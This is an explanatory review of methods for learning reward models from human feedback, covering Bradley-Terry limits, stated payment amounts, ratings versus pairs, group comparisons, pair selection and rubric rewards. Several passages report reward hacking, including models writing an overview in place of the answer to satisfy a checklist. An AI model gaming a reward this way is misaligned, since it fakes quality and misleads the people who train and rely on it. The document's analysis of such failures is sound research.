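Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people prefer one answer to another is a poor guide to how much the difference between them matters, even though Bradley-Terry models use this frequency to estimate the distance between rewards. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the model fits about the same gap to both pairs. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain each comparison only once, so its frequency cannot be known. This point is weaker,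 because a reward model learns from many similar comparisons and does not need repeats of each one.

The theorem also does not rule out some remedies that don't require numbers. For example, judges could compare answers to different requests. If they place the dangerous medical advice below the misspelled letter, and the good medical advice above the corrected letter, then the medical improvement must be larger. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparisons across requests produced better reward models than the usual comparisons within one request. These tests used an existing reward model instead of human judges, so they do not show whether people can make such comparisons well.

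Another remedy is to rank the comparisons by strength of preference. Under reasonable assumptions, this determines the rewards except for their zero point and unit. *ResponseRank* ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest response and fits the Plackett-Luce model to the gaps between rewards, so that faster choices get larger gaps. A dummy item with a fixed value of 0 comes last in every ranking, which pushes the preferred answer's reward above the other's in each pair. With one comparison per ranking, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. In simulations, it performed as well as that loss with 61% to 83% as much data, but the response times were simulated too.

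### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prefer to ask for a number. Annotators see two answers and state how much they would pay to get the better one instead of the other. Nobody actually pays. The researchers chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas an answer rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. They divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation, then train with the loss

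$$(r_A-r_B-w)^2$$

where *w* is the amount stated for getting A instead of B. Five annotators supplied more than 25,000 such judgements, and reported that each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice.

The researchers compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses the amounts.

| Experiment | Source of the preferences | Model trained | Choices only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
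| 1 | People | A mixture of two fixed models | Favoured the model people preferred in 83.3% of cases | 90.3% |
| 2 | An existing reward model | Mistral-7B | Baseline | Average reward 50% higher |
| 3 | People | Mistral-7B | Won 3.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 | 5.9% |

The first experiment is the most direct test with people. The two models differed on only three requests, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall, as well as which answer they preferred for each request and how strongly. The two training methods, adding up preference strengths and counting wins, favoured different models in 48 of 401 cases. The annotator had no overall preference in 12 of these. In the other 36, adding up strengths picked the model the annotator preferred 32 times, so it predicted overall preferences much better than counting wins did. But the same people gave both the strengths and the overall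 preferences, and they may have decided which model they preferred by adding up the strengths in their heads. Training also only set the proportions of the mixture, so the experiment is weak evidence about training a whole language model.

In the second experiment, the version of DPO that used preference strengths did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. These strengths were exact because they came from the same reward model that later scored the results, so the experiment shows how useful they would be if people could state the strength of their preferences perfectly.

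The third experiment used amounts given by people and ordinary training, and its results are much weaker. On new requests, the two trained models favoured the answer that people preferred about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without). When comparisons with larger amounts counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The version with amounts was slightly better on differences of substance but worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%). Whitfill and Slocum think it is right to prioritise substance over style. The models were also compared with GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 requests with an AI judge. Whitfill and Slocum describe the result as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is 2.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

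### Whether people can state magnitudes reliably

Developers have long avoided asking people for numbers because they expected the answers to be noisy, inconsistent between people and tiring to give. *ResponseRank* describes the strength of a preference as hard to measure reliably. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators chose among six levels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Their agreement on which response was better and by how much was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (the weighting counts large disagreements more heavily). In the crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues, people usually made more errors and took longer when they gave numbers than when they compared items.

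Whitfill and Slocum checked the quality of their amounts by looking at their distribution, inspecting examples, and testing how well two trained models predicted the amounts on new comparisons. The model trained on amounts had 56% less squared error than the one trained on choices, which shows that the amounts contain a pattern a model can learn. But the choice-trained model's rewards are in different units, so some of its error may come from the difference in scale. None of the checks repeated a question or measured agreement between annotators.

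Random errors in the amounts would matter little with enough data, because regression averages them out. Distortions that annotators share are more dangerous. In the chatbot example, if annotators overstate small differences and understate large ones, they might give 0.5 instead of 0.1 for each of the nine small improvements and 4 instead of 5 for the large loss. The gains then total 4.5 against a loss of 4, and the worse chatbot wins again. People also tend to state higher amounts than they would pay, but this does no harm if each person inflates every amount by the same factor, because dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor.

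So the theorem shows that knowing only the order of people's preferences can be insufficient, but not that people report the strength of their preferences accurately enough for that information to help. The first experiment suggests that they may, and the third doesn't settle the question.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Wang and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, collected ratings and paired comparisons for the same answers in 2024 to compare the two formats fairly. For each task, three to five annotators rated two answers on a five-point scale from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The annotators then chose the better answer on the six-level scale, which did not allow ties.

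Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them. But when both ratings were the same, annotators still favoured one answer in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons recorded differences that a five-point scale missed.

Before training, the researchers kept the three most similar judgements per task and dropped tasks in which even these were far apart, which raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing tasks with an average near zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. They cite this as a sign of good reliability, but discarding the judgements that disagree will raise agreement in any data.

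They then trained reward models from the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Training data | Use of strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | – | 93.0% |
| Pairs | None | 91.5% |
| Pairs | Margin | 91.5% |
| Pairs | Weight | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then pairs | Weight | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little, provided that the loss uses all the information in the answers. The 0.3-point gap between the model trained on ratings and the best pair-only model is too small to favour ratings. The margin loss may have done worse because it pushes the rewards to differ by at least about *m*, while the weighted loss only gives strong preferences more weight. Using both kinds of data worked best, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

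However, annotators saw both answers when they rated them, just before comparing them, so the ratings may already have been comparisons. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that seeing a second answer changes how people rate. The experiment does not show how well ratings would work if annotators saw each answer alone.

The format also made little difference to the language models the researchers trained afterwards. Three versions of DPO, which ignored preference strength, used it as a margin or used it as a weight, scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard. With the best reward model, two reinforcement learning algorithms scored 58.6 and 85.0. The choice of algorithm mattered far more than the treatment of strength, at least as scored by the benchmark's AI judge.

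### Comparing groups of clips

Annotators would have less work if one judgement could cover many items. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that arranges video clips of a simulated robot by similarity. The user selects two groups and says which is better. Groups of eight and five clips give eight paired preferences, enough to include every clip at least once. The researchers also tried using all 40 possible pairs, but robots trained this way often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

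Ten people who work with reinforcement learning trained a one-legged robot to hop to the right, once with this tool and once with ordinary paired comparisons. They gave feedback for 21 minutes in each session, and half of them started with the tool and half with the paired comparisons.

| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that contradicted the robot's true score | 12.8% | 10.8% |
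| Average score of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| People whose robot did better with this method | 3 | 7 |

The group tool also produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time. But the researchers say the gain in score is not statistically significant, and if the methods were equally good, a given method would still win at least seven of ten sessions 17% of the time. Users of the tool could choose which clips to compare and may have picked easier comparisons, so the lower error rate does not show that people judge groups more accurately than pairs. Users found the tool more useful but harder to use.

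The paper's headline result, an improvement of 69.34%, comes from simulated judges on six tasks. It appears to be a difference of 0.69 on a standardised scale, where the middle half of all results spans one unit, rather than a relative increase. The simulated users of the tool supplied 690 preferences on average, compared with 400 for pairs. When the researchers equalised the number of preferences, the tool's advantage shrank to 0.34 and was no longer significant. Groups that an algorithm selected, without a user exploring the clips, did significantly worse than pairs. Most of the benefit of groups therefore seems to come from collecting more preferences, and some perhaps from choosing better comparisons. The simulation probably exaggerates the second benefit, because the simulated users chose groups according to the true scores, which real users don't know.

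### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Developers can also reduce the work by choosing pairs well. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared random pairs with pairs chosen during the session. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, adapts the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. After each round, it estimates the chance *p* that one item will beat another and favours pairs with a high value of

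$$p(1-p)$$

This is largest when *p* is 50%, so the method favours close contests and skips those with an obvious winner.

A program simulated all the judgements by giving 100 items random true values and generating wins, losses and ties from them. The researchers then measured the correlation between the estimated values and the true ones. Random pairs with the Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat Swiss InfoGain, which used fewer than 2,500 on average, or about 86% fewer.

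The paper reports that, in another test, Swiss InfoGain made only a ninth as many comparisons (550) as a design with all 4,950 pairs, yet beat that design's correlation of about 0.96. This is hard to believe because, by standard theory, 550 comparisons among 100 such items can give a correlation of at most about 0.9, even if every pair is perfectly matched and a tie counts as half a win. The figure of nearly 2,500 comparisons is more plausible.

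The saving may be smaller with real annotators, because people take longer over close pairs and the developer has to analyse each round before choosing the next pairs. The simulation also only estimated the values of 100 fixed items, whereas a reward model has to score answers that were not in its training data. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos did not train a reward model or language model on the chosen pairs, and they present their method as a way to collect better data for the Bradley-Terry model, not as a replacement for it.

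### Rubrics instead of preferences

Since 2025, many researchers have tried rewards based on rubrics instead of general preferences. An AI judge applies the rubric to each answer, and a program combines the results into a reward. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that the usual reward model, trained on paired comparisons, is opaque and invites reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly without giving better answers. With a rubric, researchers can at least see why an answer scored well.

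*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes the most direct comparison. A large language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests, with items such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?". It scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, with help from small programs for items that code could check exactly. The researchers used the weighted average of these scores to decide which of two answers was better, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they used two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the better answer instead.

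| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (all instructions followed, strict scoring) | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 |

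The title overstates these results. Checklists were the only method that improved scores on every benchmark, but Skywork scored higher on the two that test general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Checklists scored higher on the three that test whether a model follows explicit instructions, which is also what a checklist measures. No person judged any of the training pairs, so the result can't show whether human raters should use rubrics or comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, where people used both, comparisons did better.

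The experiment also casts doubt on whether RewardBench measures how useful a reward model is for training. Skywork chose the better answer in 89.9% of the benchmark's hard conversations and the checklists did so in 80.7%, but training with the checklists produced the model that followed instructions better. Reward models with high accuracy on RewardBench, such as Wang and colleagues', may therefore not be better for training.

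Rubrics may also need less data. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) attributes reward hacking to scoring errors among the highest-scoring answers. Errors there matter most because training pushes a model towards those answers. Adding 5,000 answers from other models to 5,000 from the model being trained did not make a Bradley-Terry reward model a better guide for training. Other researchers have succeeded with such answers, but they used up to 20 million samples. Far fewer examples can be enough to write a rubric that states a general principle. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compared rubrics with rating scales instead of pairs, and found that training with rubric-based rewards worked significantly better than training with rewards based on Likert scores. Here too, AI judges supplied the rewards.

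Rubrics have their own form of reward hacking. In early tests of the checklist method, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added to every checklist a criterion that the answer must address the request directly.

Rubrics also often give the same score to answers of different quality, according to *LexReward* (2026), which covers Chinese legal questions. *LexReward* pairs answers to the same question whenever their rubric scores differ, then trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on these pairs to distinguish answers that the rubric would tie. The checklist experiment also converted its scores into pairs. Rubrics and pairs are thus only partly alternatives, since a judge can use a rubric to reach a verdict that a model then learns from through a pairwise loss.

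Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, keep the rubric but stop adding up its points. They use a model from educational testing, in which an answer of quality θ meets a criterion with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *b* is the criterion's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. In a rubric for the Moon question, nearly every answer would meet the criterion "mentions the Earth", good or bad, so meeting it is hardly evidence of quality. "Says that the Moon spins once per orbit" separates the answers much better and should count for more. On four sets of rubric-based tasks, a small language model trained this way met the criteria slightly better than one trained with a standard method, by 1.7 points on average. Since the score is itself based on rubric criteria, it does not show whether people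 would prefer the answers.
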